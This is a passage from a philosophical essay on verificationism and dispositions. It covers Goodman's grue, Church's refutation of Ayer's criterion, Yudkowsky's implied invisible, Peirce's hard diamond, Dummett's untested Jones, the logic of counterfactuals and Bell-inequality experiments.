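The law about substances is also only one of the laws that fit the observations. We can call a thing "woogar" if it is either sugar that gets wet at some time or wood that never gets wet. Every piece of woogar that anyone has put in water has dissolved, because it was sugar. Someone could then propose the law that all woogar is alike in solubility. The burnt match was wood that never got wet, so this law implies that it was soluble. Carnap's law implies that it was not, yet both laws fit every test that anyone has made.

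The law about woogar is absurd, but it is hard to say why. Nelson Goodman raised the general problem in the 1950s, in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. His best-known example is the word "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Before that date, every emerald examined is both green and grue. Yet "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined later. Goodman called the step from examined to unexamined cases *projection*, and asked which regularities we may project. He thought the problem of dispositions was a case of this, since to call an untested thing soluble is to project from things that have dissolved.

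Goodman argued that whether a word like "grue" seems gerrymandered depends on which words one starts with. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its companion "bleen" would have to mention a date to define "green". The same reply applies to the objection that "woogar" is gerrymandered because its definition mentions getting wet, while those of "wood" and "sugar" do not. Goodman's own answer was that we project the words that people have successfully projected before, which he called *entrenched*. This describes our practice fairly well but does not explain why it should work, and Goodman did not claim that it did.

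Chemistry gives a more informative answer for the match by explaining why wood does not dissolve. Its cellulose forms long chains that hold together in water, and these chains are there whether or not the wood ever gets wet. No comparable explanation covers woogar. But the explanation for wood depends on further laws about cellulose, and somebody could construct strange rivals to those laws too, so the same problem arises again.

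Goodman's problem matters here because two people might accept the same reduction sentence and observations but still extend "soluble" to dry things in opposite ways. If the extension is only a convention, neither of them is wrong about the match. But if one of them is wrong, the claim about the match has content beyond the tests that introduced the word.

### Every test depends on something else

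The burnt match is an example of indirect verification, in which we check a claim about something nobody tested by observing something else and assuming that the two are connected. In the same way, we judge the cupboard glass by the hundred glasses that inspectors dropped, assuming that glasses from one batch behave alike.

Direct tests also need linking assumptions, though we are less likely to notice them. Ayer argued in *Language, Truth and Logic* that people who take an observation to refute a hypothesis presuppose that certain conditions held. If a sugar lump fails to dissolve, perhaps sugar is not soluble, but perhaps the liquid was not water or somebody had varnished the lump. We can always blame the conditions and keep the hypothesis without contradicting ourselves. Ayer concluded that no hypothesis can be conclusively refuted, any more than it can be conclusively verified.

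So a criterion of meaning has to let us use other premises when we work out what a sentence implies for observation. Ayer's first criterion, of 1936, put no limit on those premises. Berlin showed that "the Absolute is lazy" therefore met it, because together with "if the Absolute is lazy, this is white" it implies that this is white. In the second edition of 1946 Ayer conceded that the criterion gave meaning to any statement whatever. He saw that allowing no other premises would rule out Berlin's example, but this would also exclude every hypothetical statement, including claims about dispositions. Requiring possible falsification instead would not help, because "the Absolute is lazy" together with "if the Absolute is lazy, this is not white" conflicts with the observation that this is white.

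### Ayer's criterion of 1946

To fix this, Ayer restricted the further premises. He distinguished two ways a statement can be verifiable, and defined an observation statement as one that records an actual or possible observation.

A statement is *directly verifiable* if it is an observation statement, or if, together with one or more observation statements, it entails some observation statement that those others do not entail alone.

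A statement is *indirectly verifiable* if it meets two conditions. First, together with certain other premises, it entails at least one directly verifiable statement that those premises do not entail on their own. Second, each of those premises is analytic (true by virtue of its meaning), is directly verifiable, or can be independently shown to be indirectly verifiable.

A statement that is not analytic then has literal meaning only if it is directly or indirectly verifiable.

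"The glass is fragile" still passes, and at the first stage, because the only other premise it needs is the observation statement "a hammer strikes the glass". The second stage is for scientific theories about things that nobody can see. Ayer allowed analytic premises so that a scientist could supply a "dictionary" connecting the words of such a theory with observation, and he thought metaphysicians offered none. Carnap's reduction sentence for "soluble" looks like an entry in such a dictionary, although it covers only part of the word's use.

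The new criterion excludes Berlin's trick, or at least makes it harder. "If the Absolute is lazy, this is white" can no longer serve as a premise unless somebody first shows that it is verifiable without relying on "The Absolute is lazy."

### Church's proof

The logician Alonzo Church (1949), in *Alfred Jules Ayer, Language, Truth and Logic*, a review of two pages, showed that the restriction does not work. He needed only three observation statements, none of which entails either of the others. Let these be:

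- p: "this is white"
- q: "a bell is ringing"
- r: "there is a smell of smoke"

Let S be any sentence at all, such as "the Absolute is lazy". Now put together the following compound sentence, and call it C:

> C: (not-p and q) or (r and not-S)

In English, the sentence is "Either this is not white and a bell is ringing, or there is a smell of smoke and the Absolute is not lazy." It is grammatical, though nobody would have a reason to say it. The proof, which the University of Notre Dame notes set out in detail, goes as follows.

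1. Add p to C. If this is white, the first half of C is false, so the second half must be true, and r follows. But p alone does not entail r. So C, together with an observation statement, entails a further observation statement, and C is directly verifiable.
2. Add S to C. If the Absolute is lazy, the second half of C is false, so the first half must be true, and q follows.
3. Suppose that C alone does not entail q. Then S entails q with the help of C, and C does not entail q without S. Since C is directly verifiable, Ayer's rule permits it as a premise. So S is indirectly verifiable.
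4. Suppose instead that C alone does entail q. C is true whenever its second half is true, so "r and not-S" must also entail q. But r alone does not entail q. So not-S, together with the observation statement r, entails a further observation statement, and not-S is directly verifiable.

Either C entails q or it does not, so for any sentence S, either S or its negation is verifiable. The sentence about the Absolute presumably falls under the third step, since a smell of smoke and an energetic Absolute do not entail that a bell is ringing. "The Absolute is lazy" therefore has literal meaning by Ayer's criterion.

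It would not help much to say that in some cases only the negation counts as meaningful. If "the Absolute is not lazy" means something, then presumably "the Absolute is lazy" does too. Carnap had already complained that Schlick's criterion of meaning could make a sentence meaningful and its negation meaningless, which he thought very inconvenient.

Philosophers have tried many repairs. Blumson (2020), in *Relevance and Verification*, cites about two dozen works on the problem and reports no consensus that any revision succeeds. He proposes keeping Ayer's first criterion and changing the logic. In a *relevant logic*, a conclusion follows only if the premises are relevant to it in a technical sense. Relevant logicians reject the rule that takes us from "A or B" and "not A" to "B", which the first two steps of Church's proof use. Blumson constructs a model in which the first criterion then excludes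 some sentences. But we also use the rule when we know that the keys are in the drawer or the coat, find that they are not in the drawer, and conclude that they are in the coat. Blumson does not claim that relevant logic is better for every purpose. Giving up the rule seems a lot to sacrifice for a criterion of meaning, particularly because a verificationist needs ordinary reasoning to get from theories to observations.

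### Why the linking assumption needs support

C has a problem unrelated to its logical form. It is hard to see what observation could give us a reason to believe C and still leave S with anything to predict. We might observe that the thing in front of us is not white and that a bell is ringing. Then C is true, but S and C together imply only that a bell is ringing, which we already knew. Otherwise, C is true only if there is a smell of smoke and the Absolute is not lazy, and nobody has any idea how to find out whether the Absolute is lazy.

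By contrast, the inspectors can support the assumption that glasses from one batch behave alike by dropping glasses from many batches, without dropping the one in the cupboard. They can do this before anyone has said anything about the cupboard glass, and the results might go against the assumption. If the results support it, the inspectors already have reason to believe the assumption when they use it to conclude that the cupboard glass is fragile.

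Ayer required the linking premises to be verifiable but did not require anyone to have evidence for them. C and the assumption about batches both meet his condition, so the criterion can't distinguish between them, even though only one has support of its own.

It is reasonable to require a well-supported assumption linking a sentence to observation before we accept the observation as evidence, but this requirement should not be part of the criterion of meaning. Adding it would exclude C, but it would also make meaning depend on what people happen to have found out. Before the doctors in Carnap's story discovered the chemical property of the blood, they had no supported link between a healthy woman's blood and her disposition to develop the symptom. They still understood the claim that she had the disposition, which is why they could look for such a link.

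Church's proof therefore counts most against the search for a formal test that separates meaningful sentences from meaningless ones. It counts less against the general idea behind verificationism, which Uebel describes as tying a claim's meaning to some difference people could detect between its being true and its being false. One can accept this idea for claims about the unstruck glass without having a formal test that also classifies sentences about the Absolute.

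### Sentences in groups

The logical empiricist Carl Hempel found a simpler difficulty with Ayer's test. "This is red and the Absolute is lazy" passes because it entails "this is red". If the whole sentence is meaningful, it is presumably true or false, and it is then hard to deny that its second half is true or false too. The same problem arises with dispositions. "The glass is fragile and has a secret grief that it would never show" entails that the glass breaks if a hammer strikes it, although the part about grief contributes nothing to that entailment.

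Testing each half of the sentence separately rules out the claim about grief, but it also rules out too much. A statement about how the atoms in the glass bond would fail the same test, because it implies nothing about hammer blows unless it is combined with mechanics, some facts about the surface of the glass and a description of the blow.

Hempel and the American philosopher W. V. Quine both concluded, around 1950, that we have to compare experience with something larger than a single sentence. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), Quine argued that we test our statements about the world together. Suppose somebody drops the cupboard glass on a stone floor and it survives. We might conclude that the glass was not fragile, give up the assumption that glasses from one batch behave alike, or decide that the floor was softer than it looked. Quine held that we can keep any statement if we change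 enough of the others. Which change we make depends on how much it would disrupt our other beliefs.

The same is true of scientific words, such as Mellor's example, "mass". Newton's laws connect a body's mass with how it accelerates under every possible force and how strongly it attracts every other body at every distance. None of these connections on its own defines "mass", and when physicists later gave up some of them, it was not clear that they had stopped talking about the same property. People learn "mass" and "force" together, by learning a theory that uses both. Mellor does not think this circle is vicious, provided that some of our words are also connected to observation directly, and not only through other words.

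On this view, the claim that an unstruck glass is fragile doesn't need a test of its own, because it belongs to a body of beliefs about glass that people have tested in many other ways. It is connected to observation in much the same way as the claim that the glass has a mass of 200 grams.

But it is less helpful to anyone who wants a criterion that excludes things. If the unit is a whole theory, then physics plus "the Absolute is lazy" is also a theory, and it agrees with observation exactly as well as physics does. Hempel suggested that we stop looking for a sharp line and compare whole systems by their clarity, their power to explain and predict, their simplicity, and how well observation confirms them. Physics with the Absolute added is then worse than physics, because it is more complicated and no more predictive. This seems right, but we use the same grounds to choose between theories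 that we already understand, so the comparison gives us a reason to leave the Absolute out without showing that the sentence about it has no meaning.

### The photon that nobody can catch

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) makes a similar argument in *Belief in the Implied Invisible*. He was writing for a community that discusses how to reason well, now centred on the website LessWrong, and wanted to correct the idea that anything we can't see does not exist.

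Suppose you send a photon, a single particle of light, into the empty space between clusters of galaxies. You can't catch up with it, since it is moving at the speed of light. If the expansion of the universe is accelerating, then eventually nothing that happens to the photon can ever affect you. Even if aliens caught it and set off at once to tell you, they would never arrive. Yudkowsky says it would be silly to think the photon vanishes at that moment. That would violate the conservation of energy, and the photon would have to disappear just when you lost the ability to check.

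Yudkowsky argues that believing in the photon does not violate Occam's razor, because the razor, properly understood, counts laws and not things. He appeals to two mathematical versions of the razor, Solomonoff induction and minimum message length, which both measure a theory's complexity roughly by the length of its statement. A theory that takes 100 bits to state has about 2^100 possible rivals of the same length, so it starts with a probability of about 1 in 2^100. A billion further galaxies that obey the same equations add nothing to the length, but a rule that photons vanish when they pass out of reach does. If that rule took another 20 bits to state, the theory that included it would start out about a million times less probable.

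We can put the comparison in a formula. Let T be ordinary physics, let V be ordinary physics with the vanishing rule added, and let E be everything that anyone ever observes. By Bayes's theorem:

> P(T given E) / P(V given E) = [P(E given T) / P(E given V)] × [P(T) / P(V)]

The two theories give the same probability to everything we could observe, so the first fraction on the right is 1. The odds after all the evidence are therefore the same as the odds before it, a million to one. Experiments have made T far more credible than most of its rivals, but only the preference for shorter theories makes it more credible than V.

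Yudkowsky therefore distinguishes the *implied invisible* from the *additional invisible*. The distant photon's continued existence is an implied invisible. It follows from equations we believe because they are simple and have survived a great many tests, so we do not believe it as a separate fact. If someone believed without any reason that a monster ate the photon, or merely that it hit a speck of dust on the way, that would be an additional invisible event.

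This is close to what Carnap did with the match. Experimenters test a law where they can, and then apply it where they can't. Carnap called the second step partly a convention, whereas Yudkowsky calls it a logical consequence of what we already believe. Goodman's problem remains in either case. The length of a theory depends on the language it is written in, and a language could have a short word for "exists until it is out of reach, and then vanishes". Changing the language provably alters the lengths by no more than a fixed amount, but that amount might be more than 20 bits. So the argument depends on the judgement that our usual language of physics is not a "grue" language. Hardly anyone doubts this, but the photon example gives no independent reason to believe it.

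### A question about meaning or about evidence?

A strict verificationist can say that "the photon still exists" and "the photon has vanished" are both meaningless, because accepting one rather than the other doesn't change what anyone expects to observe. One reader made a similar reply to Yudkowsky, saying that someone who thought the universe ended at the limits of possible interaction would expect exactly the same experiences as Yudkowsky, so the reader could not see the point of arguing about it.

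*The Short Case for Verificationism*, a later post on LessWrong, defends a position of this kind with a different argument. It starts from the possibility of a "level IV multiverse", the physicist Max Tegmark's name for a reality in which every mathematical structure exists. If such a reality is possible, we can't know that we are not in it. And if we are in it, the post argues, claims about what exists in our world are meaningless, because we have copies both in worlds where the claims are true and in worlds where they are false. So we can't know that such claims are meaningful.

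The argument seems to confuse meaning with truth value. If "there is a photon out there" is true in some worlds and false in others, then it means something in each of them. It may have no single truth value for a person who exists in all of them at once, but it would still have a meaning. In the discussion, the post's author suggests that a claim is meaningful if it can be true and can be false, and the photon claim meets that standard. Another participant objects that questions about what exists could be meaningful even if we can't answer them. The premise about copies is also doubtful, since someone might hold that each copy is a different person in a single definite world.

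But the defender of the strict criterion has a better point about simplicity. He accepts Occam's razor, but only as a way of choosing a model for making predictions. On this view, when we prefer T to V we are choosing the more convenient instrument, and the photon beyond our reach is a by-product of the choice. Yudkowsky's argument does not refute this. He assigns a probability to the photon's still existing, which makes sense only if "the photon still exists" already means something. His argument therefore shows only that if the claim has meaning, we have good evidence that it is true.

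In *The Fabric of Real Things* (2012), Yudkowsky asks for a rule that would limit us to meaningful beliefs without excluding anything that could be true. He rejects the rule that a belief must make a difference to the senses. One of his examples is the claim that on 22 March 2003 the particles at the centre of the Sun briefly arranged themselves into a chocolate cake. Nobody will ever be able to test this claim, but we understand it well enough to be sure that it is false. The example counts against the sensory rule only for someone who agrees that the claim is false rather than meaningless. Still, the cake is easier to describe than many things that verificationists accepted, and Schlick, who required only describability, would have accepted the claim as meaningful.

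Yudkowsky's final example is the hardest case for the strict view. Suppose we can send a ship to a distant cluster of galaxies, where the passengers will found a colony and live happily, but by the time they arrive they will be unable to send any message back. Before deciding whether to pay for the ship, most people would want to know whether the colonists will live or will cease to exist on the way, and they would not accept that these are two ways of saying the same thing. A strict verificationist can keep to his position anyway. The defender on LessWrong suggests that, on his view, some people's goals may be "somewhat incoherent", though he does not insist on it. But someone who would pay for a ship that goes on existing, and not for one that vanishes, has understood a difference between them that no observation of his could reveal.

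A glass that melted before anyone struck it is in some ways an easier case than the ship. People can test other glasses as often as they like, and they could have examined this one's surface while it existed. If a well-tested theory of glass, together with the facts about this glass, implies that it would have broken if struck, then its fragility is an implied invisible, and we can accept it on the strength of the theory. Courage is harder, because it has no laws like those that imply the photon's continued existence. A person who says that an untested man was brave relies on a much rougher linking assumption, such as that men with his history usually stand firm, and the claim about him can be no better supported than that assumption.

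## Is there a fact about what an untested thing would have done?

There may be a fact about whether an untested man was brave, however poor the evidence. If there is no such fact, better evidence would not have helped. Schlick and Carnap mainly asked what gives such a claim its meaning. Peirce also considered whether it has a truth value, and he gave opposite answers at different times in his life.

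### Peirce changes his mind about a diamond

In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear*, Peirce (1878) called a thing hard if many other substances will not scratch it. He added that there is "absolutely no difference between a hard thing and a soft thing" until someone tests them. He then imagined a diamond that crystallises inside a cushion of soft cotton and stays there until it burns up, so that nothing ever presses on it. He asked whether it would be false to say that this diamond was soft.

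Peirce thought that what would have happened in circumstances that never arose is "not a question of fact", only of how best to arrange the facts. He argued that we could say all hard bodies are perfectly soft until something touches them, and that they get harder as the pressure increases. This would be a clumsy way to talk, but it would not get any fact wrong, because everything that actually happens would be the same.

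Peirce's other example is a man who has done something shameful and wonders whether he could have resisted. If the man wants to blame himself, he can truly say that he would have done otherwise if he had willed to. If he is considering the power of temptation, he can also truly say that he would have given in however hard he struggled. Peirce saw no objection to accepting both, since a false supposition may have contradictory results. This holds for the material conditional, but the same rule would make "the diamond would have crumbled under a fingernail" as true as "the diamond would have resisted".

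The example does show that people hold different facts fixed for different purposes. But once a speaker has made clear what he is holding fixed, the answer is no longer up to him. Peirce's own theory of belief also needed facts about untested cases, which he denied for the diamond. In the same paper, he distinguishes beliefs by the habits they produce, and says that the identity of a habit depends on how it might lead us to act in any possible circumstances, "no matter how improbable they may be". Two people could therefore have different beliefs because they would act differently in an emergency that never happens. If there is no fact about what they would do, it is hard to see how there could be a fact about this difference in their beliefs.

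By 1905 Peirce had changed his mind. He returned to the diamond in *Issues of Pragmaticism*, the second of three papers in *The Monist* that began with *What Pragmatism Is* (Peirce 1905). He now thought it perverse to say that the diamond was not really hard merely because no other stone happened to rub against it. Its hardness was connected to its other properties, such as being a crystal of pure carbon, and all tested diamonds were hard. In a manuscript from about the same time, he called it a real fact that the diamond would resist pressure.

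The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Sanders Peirce* traces the change to his view of possibility. In the 1870s, he took "this is possible" to mean only that the speaker does not know it to be false. Around 1896 or 1897, he came to believe that some possibilities are real regardless of what anyone knows, and he called them "would-bes". He also changed the conditionals he used to explain a concept, from "If anyone rubs the diamond, it will not be scratched" to "if anyone were to rub the diamond, it would not be scratched". The second can be true of a diamond that nobody ever rubs.

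Peirce's theory of meaning gave him a further reason. In *Peirce's Maxim of Pragmatism*, Schmidt (2020) collects 61 formulations of the maxim and argues that Peirce explained a concept by how people who accepted it would deliberately act. On this view, someone who believes that a stone is hard is resolved, among other things, to use it if he needs to cut glass. Peirce wrote in 1905 that the conditionals in such resolutions "must be capable of being true", whatever anyone thinks about them, which he said amounts to saying that "possibility is sometimes of a real kind".

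Suppose a glazier had considered taking the diamond out of the cotton to cut a window pane. He would have been right to expect it to work, which is hard to explain if there was no fact about what the diamond would do. Peirce's later view is therefore much better. But the example shows only that *some* counterfactuals about untested things are true. Diamonds are reliably hard, so tests on other diamonds tell us a great deal about this one. People are less uniform, so tests on other people tell us less about what an untested person would have done.

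### Jones, who never met danger

In *Truth* (1959), the Oxford philosopher Michael Dummett raised the problem with the example of Jones, a man now dead who never encountered danger. Two speakers argue about whether "Either Jones was brave or he was not" has to be true. A. C. H. Wright quotes the passage at length in *Dispositions and Anti-Realism* (1971).

1. "Jones was brave" means that if Jones had encountered danger, he would have acted bravely. "Jones was not brave" means that if he had encountered danger, he would not have acted bravely.
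2. We learn to assert such conditionals on certain kinds of grounds, such as how a man behaved on other occasions. If one of them is true, something of this kind makes it true.
3. Perhaps we could know every fact of this kind about Jones and still have no ground for asserting either conditional.
4. In that case, anyone who insists that one of the conditionals is true must believe in some extraordinary fact that makes it true, "perhaps known only to God".
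5. Anyone who rejects extraordinary facts of this kind has no reason to insist that Jones was either brave or not brave.

Dummett recommended rejecting the idea that there is always a fact about what an untested thing would have done. Weisberger's *Errata* to a 1989 note on Dummett describes the alternative as belief in a "spiritual mechanism" of character. If such a mechanism made Jones brave, even though his courage was never tested, then "brave" would have a meaning that nobody gave it, because we learned the word from how people act.

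The third step is qualified with "perhaps", and Dummett needs nothing stronger. Most people who never meet danger still leave some evidence, such as how they took bad news or whether they stood up to a bully at school. But a law of logic has to hold in every case, and Dummett is asking whether this one would hold if there were no evidence.

Dummett comes closest to the verificationists in the second step, but he still holds that "Jones was brave" is meaningful, because we know exactly what would have shown Jones to be brave. The word "brave" covers Jones, but there may be nothing about Jones that makes it true or false of him. Carnap left the burnt match unclassified for a different reason, which was that the rule for the word did not cover the match.

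Dummett called someone who accepts this reasoning an *anti-realist* about character. A *realist* thinks the claim must be true or false regardless of any possible evidence. Dummett modelled this disagreement on one in mathematics, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Dummett (1925—2011)* illustrates with Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. A realist about mathematics thinks the conjecture is either true or false even if no proof or counterexample exists. *Intuitionists*, who believe mathematicians construct the objects they study, think only a proof could make it true, so they do not assume it is either true or false.

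A. C. H. Wright argues against anti-realism but concedes that it is more plausible for character than for history. Either Richard III killed Edward V or he did not, and a witness might have seen what happened. But nobody could have watched Jones behave bravely in a danger that never occurred.

### Keeping "brave or not brave"

*Bivalence*, the principle that every statement is either true or false, is easily confused with the law of *excluded middle*, the principle that "P or not P" holds for every statement P. An anti-realist who gives up bivalence normally stops relying on excluded middle too, but does not call it false. A. C. H. Wright describes the typical anti-realist as refusing either to assert the law in general or to deny it.

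Crispin Wright, in *Dummett and Revisionism*, asks whether an anti-realist has to go this far. One difficulty is what "not" should mean. In mathematics, intuitionists count "not P" as proved when they can show that P cannot be proved. If we apply a similar rule to Jones, and know that no evidence of his bravery or cowardice could ever turn up, we may assert both that he was not brave and that he was not a coward. But a lack of evidence about a dead man should not entitle us to any conclusion about his character. Wright thinks it is an open question how an anti-realist should explain "not" outside mathematics.

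He also shows how someone could keep excluded middle without bivalence. We are sometimes willing to say that a colour is "either red or orange" while admitting that neither word fits it. He develops a suggestion of Dummett's to extend this to statements about the past: a statement counts as true if it holds in every consistent, sufficiently detailed history of the world that we have no reason to doubt. Some of these histories would contain "Jones was brave" and the others "Jones was not brave", so "Jones was brave or he was not" would count as true, although neither half would.

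This proposal keeps the logical law that most people want to keep, but it implies that neither half is true. That doesn't satisfy a realist, who thinks that one half is true and we just can't tell which.

### What could have made Jones brave?

The obvious realist reply is that bravery presumably has a categorical basis in the nervous system. A. C. H. Wright says that a person either has this basis or lacks it. Any such basis in Jones would have been there whether or not he met danger, and a sufficiently well-informed neurologist could have looked for it.

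Explaining bravery by the nervous system differs from explaining it by behaviour. *A guide to reading "The Reality of the Past"* points out that someone who says thoughts are brain events can still be a realist about thoughts if he is a realist about brain events. But someone who says bravery is only behaviour has nothing to be a realist about when the behaviour never occurs.

An anti-realist may reply that we learned the word "brave" from people's conduct, so it cannot mean a state of the nervous system. The realist can agree. When the doctors in Carnap's example discovered a property of the blood that went with a disposition, they learned how to detect the disposition without changing what the word for it meant. Neurologists might likewise discover a state of the nervous system that goes with bravery. That would be an ordinary physical fact, so the realist could accept it without believing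 in a spiritual mechanism.

A better reply for the anti-realist is that different brave people may have different bases for their bravery, as different fragile things do for their fragility. If B is the structure that neurologists have found in brave people, "Jones had B or he did not" implies that Jones was brave or not brave only if everyone with B would act bravely and everyone without it would not. The realist can avoid this objection by defining the basis as *any* structure that would have led Jones to act bravely. But "he had such a structure or he did not" then just repeats the original question and assumes the law of excluded middle, which the anti-realist was asked to accept. A. C. H. Wright admits that some of his arguments assume that a person must either have the basis or lack it, but he hopes that the absurdity of denying this counts in favour of realism.

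It probably does count for something. Most of us would find it very strange if Jones neither had nor lacked a particular arrangement of nerve cells. But that arrangement settles how he would have acted only if we also specify the danger. Jones might have run into a burning house for his daughter but not for a stranger. If we describe the danger in full detail and the laws of nature are deterministic, his condition and the danger together determine what he would have done. If the description is vague or the outcome depends partly on chance, there may be no single answer, even though his nervous system was in a definite state.

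Other realists say that a disposition needs no further basis. George Molnar argued in *Powers* (2003) that the dispositions of fundamental particles, such as an electron's disposition to attract and repel, have none. If he is right, perhaps Jones could also have been brave without any further basis.

This is plausible for electrons because physicists have measured the charge of a great many of them and found no differences, so they have good reason to say what an untested electron would do. We have no such reason to say what Jones would have done, because people differ in courage. People also have inner parts that affect how they behave. If we said that Jones was "just brave", with nothing about him that explained it, we would be accepting the same kind of fact that Dummett described as known only to God.

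### The coin nobody tossed

The first step of Dummett's argument also assumes that if it is wrong to say "Jones would have acted bravely", it is right to say "Jones would not have acted bravely". Whether this holds depends on the logic of counterfactuals, which philosophers disagree about.

Suppose someone mints a coin and melts it down before anyone tosses it. Suppose also that a toss would have had an even chance of heads or tails, with no hidden factor settling the result, and that the coin could not have landed on its edge. If someone had tossed it, would it have landed heads?

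In Robert Stalnaker's theory of counterfactuals, we evaluate the sentence by considering a single situation, the one most similar to the actual one in which someone tosses the coin. The coin lands either heads or tails in that situation. So either it would have landed heads or it would not have. Logicians call this principle *conditional excluded middle*, and write it, for any A and C:

> (if A were so, C would be so) or (if A were so, C would not be so)

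The coin gives us no reason to choose a situation where it lands heads over one where it lands tails. Stalnaker accepted this and held that neither half of the principle is definitely true, but that the whole principle is true because it comes out true whichever situation we choose. Crispin Wright treats the histories in much the same way.

David Lewis rejected the principle. Situations where the coin lands heads are no closer to the actual situation than those where it lands tails, so by his truth condition "it would have landed heads" and "it would have landed tails" are both false.

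| If someone had tossed the coin ... | Stalnaker | Lewis |
|---|---|---|
| it would have landed heads | neither true nor false | false |
| it would have landed tails | neither true nor false | false |
| it would have landed heads, or else it would have landed tails | true | false |
| it would have landed either heads or tails | true | true |

Only the third row gives one particular result that would have occurred, although the last two rows look alike. Lewis also held that "it is false that it would have landed heads" means the same as "it might not have landed heads", which is weaker than "it would have landed tails".

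Stalnaker's principle fits how people usually talk. If one gambler says "you would have won" and another says "no, I wouldn't have", they both seem to be contradicting each other, not overlooking the possibility that they are both wrong. But it is odd to insist on a choice between heads and tails when nothing in the world favours either. For a chancy coin, Lewis's answer seems more natural, although Stalnaker's says nearly the same thing in different words. Neither of them thinks that there is a hidden fact about how the coin would have landed. (The puzzle does not arise for a program that runs without randomness, whose fixed parameters determine its output for each exact input.)

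Lewis's view gives Dummett's dilemma about Jones a simple solution. "Jones was brave" is true if he would have acted bravely in danger. Otherwise he was not brave, whether he would have run away or might have acted either way. "Jones was brave or he was not" is then true, and needs no extraordinary fact to make it true. But this makes "not brave" a very mild description, since it also applies to a man whose conduct in danger would have been as random as a coin toss, and it would be unfair to call him a coward.

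### How many ordinary claims survive?

If a coin's even chance of tails makes "it would have landed heads" false, would a much smaller chance of tails also make it false? Alan Hájek pursues this question in *Most Counterfactuals Are False*, a manuscript that philosophers have discussed for many years.

According to quantum mechanics, if I let go of a glass, there is a tiny chance that its particles would all move so that it flew sideways instead of falling. So the glass might not fall. But "it would fall, although it might not" sounds like a contradiction, and Hájek concludes that "if I let go of this glass, it would fall" is false. Since nearly everything that could happen to ordinary objects involves a similar chance, he concludes that nearly all the counterfactuals people assert are false too. A similar problem arises when the antecedent is unspecific. For example, "if I dropped this glass"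 doesn't specify how it is dropped, and the number of pieces it would break into depends on that.

We can't avoid this by saying that a thing would have happened whenever its chance of happening was high enough, unless only certainty is high enough. Suppose a lottery was never held, but if it had been, exactly one of its million tickets would have won, chosen at random. Each ticket would have had a 999,999 in a million chance of losing. If that is high enough, then ticket 1 would have lost, ticket 2 would have lost, and so on for every ticket. On both Stalnaker's and Lewis's accounts, it follows that no ticket would have won. But one ticket would have won, so that chance is not high enough. The same argument works with a larger lottery for any chance short of certainty.

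Another solution, from Lewis, is that a situation in which many particles happen to move in a way that produces a remarkable result is less similar to ours than one in which nothing remarkable happens, so we can ignore it. This may solve the problem for the glass that flies sideways, but not for the lottery, because ticket 4,117 winning isn't remarkable. Stalnaker could deny that "might not" contradicts "would", since on his view "it might not fall" often means only that we can't rule out its not falling.

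Hájek points out that "the glass would very probably fall" is still true. That seems to be enough for dispositions. "Fragile" could mean only that a glass would very probably break if dropped, since a buyer wants to know how likely that is, and the hundred glasses on the stone floor are evidence about it. Jones's friends could likewise say that he would probably have acted bravely, although that claim also needs something to make it true.

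### Measurements that nobody made

Nobody can check whether there was a fact about how the melted coin would have landed. But in quantum physics, experimenters can test a class of claims about measurements that nobody made. The physicist John Bell discovered how in 1964, and John Clauser and three colleagues published the version below in 1969.

A source sends one particle to Alice and another to Bob, who are far apart. Alice and Bob each have two buttons, which measure their particle in two different ways. Each can press only one button for each pair of particles, and each measurement gives +1 or −1.

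Suppose that each pair carries a result for every button, whether or not anyone presses it. Let A₁ and A₂ be the results that Alice would get from her two buttons, and B₁ and B₂ the results that Bob would get from his. Suppose also that Alice's results do not depend on which button Bob presses, and that his do not depend on hers. Then each pair has four definite numbers, and we can combine them like this:

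> S = A₁B₁ + A₁B₂ + A₂B₁ − A₂B₂
>
> S = A₁(B₁ + B₂) + A₂(B₁ − B₂)

B₁ and B₂ are either the same or opposite. If they are the same, the second bracket is 0 and the first is +2 or −2. If they are opposite, the first bracket is 0 and the second is +2 or −2. Multiplying by A₁ or A₂ can only change the sign. So S is +2 or −2 for every pair, and its average over many pairs cannot be more than 2.

Alice and Bob can't work out S for a single pair, because they would each have to press both buttons. But they can choose their buttons at random for each of many pairs, then sort the pairs into four groups by which buttons they pressed. From each group they get the average of one of the four products. If their choices are independent of the numbers the particles carry, each group is a fair sample of all the pairs. The sum of the first three averages, minus the fourth, should therefore be at most 2, apart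 from sampling error.

Quantum mechanics predicts a larger value. If the particles are prepared in a suitable *entangled* state, in which the results on the two sides are correlated, and the measurements are suitably chosen, the first three averages are each about 0.707 and the fourth is about −0.707. Together they give 2√2, or about 2.83.

In 2015 Bas Hensen and colleagues at Delft measured a value of 2.42, with a standard error of 0.20, in 245 trials on electrons in two diamonds about 1.3 kilometres apart. Earlier experiments had also exceeded 2, but in some of them a signal could have passed between the two sides in time to affect the results, and in others the detectors missed so many particles that the ones they caught might have been unrepresentative. The Delft group closed both loopholes by choosing and completing each side's measurement before light could have crossed from the other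 side, and by counting a result from both sides in every trial.

The Delft experiment had so few trials that its evidence alone was modest. By the group's cautious analysis, a result at least this extreme had about a 4 per cent chance of occurring if the limit of 2 held. Later the same year, teams in Vienna and in Boulder, Colorado, closed the same loopholes using pairs of photons and obtained much stronger statistical evidence.

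These experiments show that three assumptions cannot all be true: that the particles carry a result for every measurement, that each result is independent of what happens at the other side, and that the experimenters' choices are independent of the results the particles carry. The experiments do not show which of these to reject.

David Bohm's 1952 theory keeps definite results and gives up the second assumption. In it, the initial state of the particles and the apparatus determines what Alice would see for any combination of buttons, but her result can depend on which button Bob presses, however far away he is. A few physicists give up the third assumption instead. They suggest that something in the distant past affects both the particles and the choice of buttons, so that the pairs in each group are not a fair sample. This is hard to refute, but someone could use the same reasoning to dismiss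 any drug trial result he disliked.

Giving up the first assumption is the most popular response, but by itself it doesn't explain the experiments. Bell later showed that the limit of 2 also applies to theories in which the particles carry only *chances* of each result, as long as the chances on each side don't depend on which button is pressed or what result occurs on the other side. Someone who denies that unmade measurements have definite results must still explain why the actual results are so strongly correlated.

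The Israeli physicist Asher Peres gave the first response its best-known slogan in the title of a 1978 paper, *Unperformed Experiments Have No Results*. If Alice and Bob both press their first buttons, they learn A₁ and B₁, but not the results A₂ and B₂ that they would have got from the other buttons. Peres showed that, if we assume that Alice's results do not depend on Bob's choice, no way of filling in the missing results over many pairs agrees with the predictions of quantum mechanics. He concluded that we should not talk as if those results existed.

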